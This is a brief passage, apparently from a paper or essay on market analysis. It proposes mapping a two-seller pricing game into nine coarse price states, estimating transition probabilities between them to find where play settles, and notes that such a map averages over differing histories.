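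A complete strategy graph is impossible for the same reason, but a rough map might still be useful. If an analyst sorted prices into low, middle and high, a market with two sellers would have only nine states, and repeated queries could estimate the chance of moving from each state to every other. Ye's method for random demand could then find the groups of states where play ends up. But each state on this map would combine many different histories and notes, so two markets with the same prices could behave differently, and the map would show only their average.
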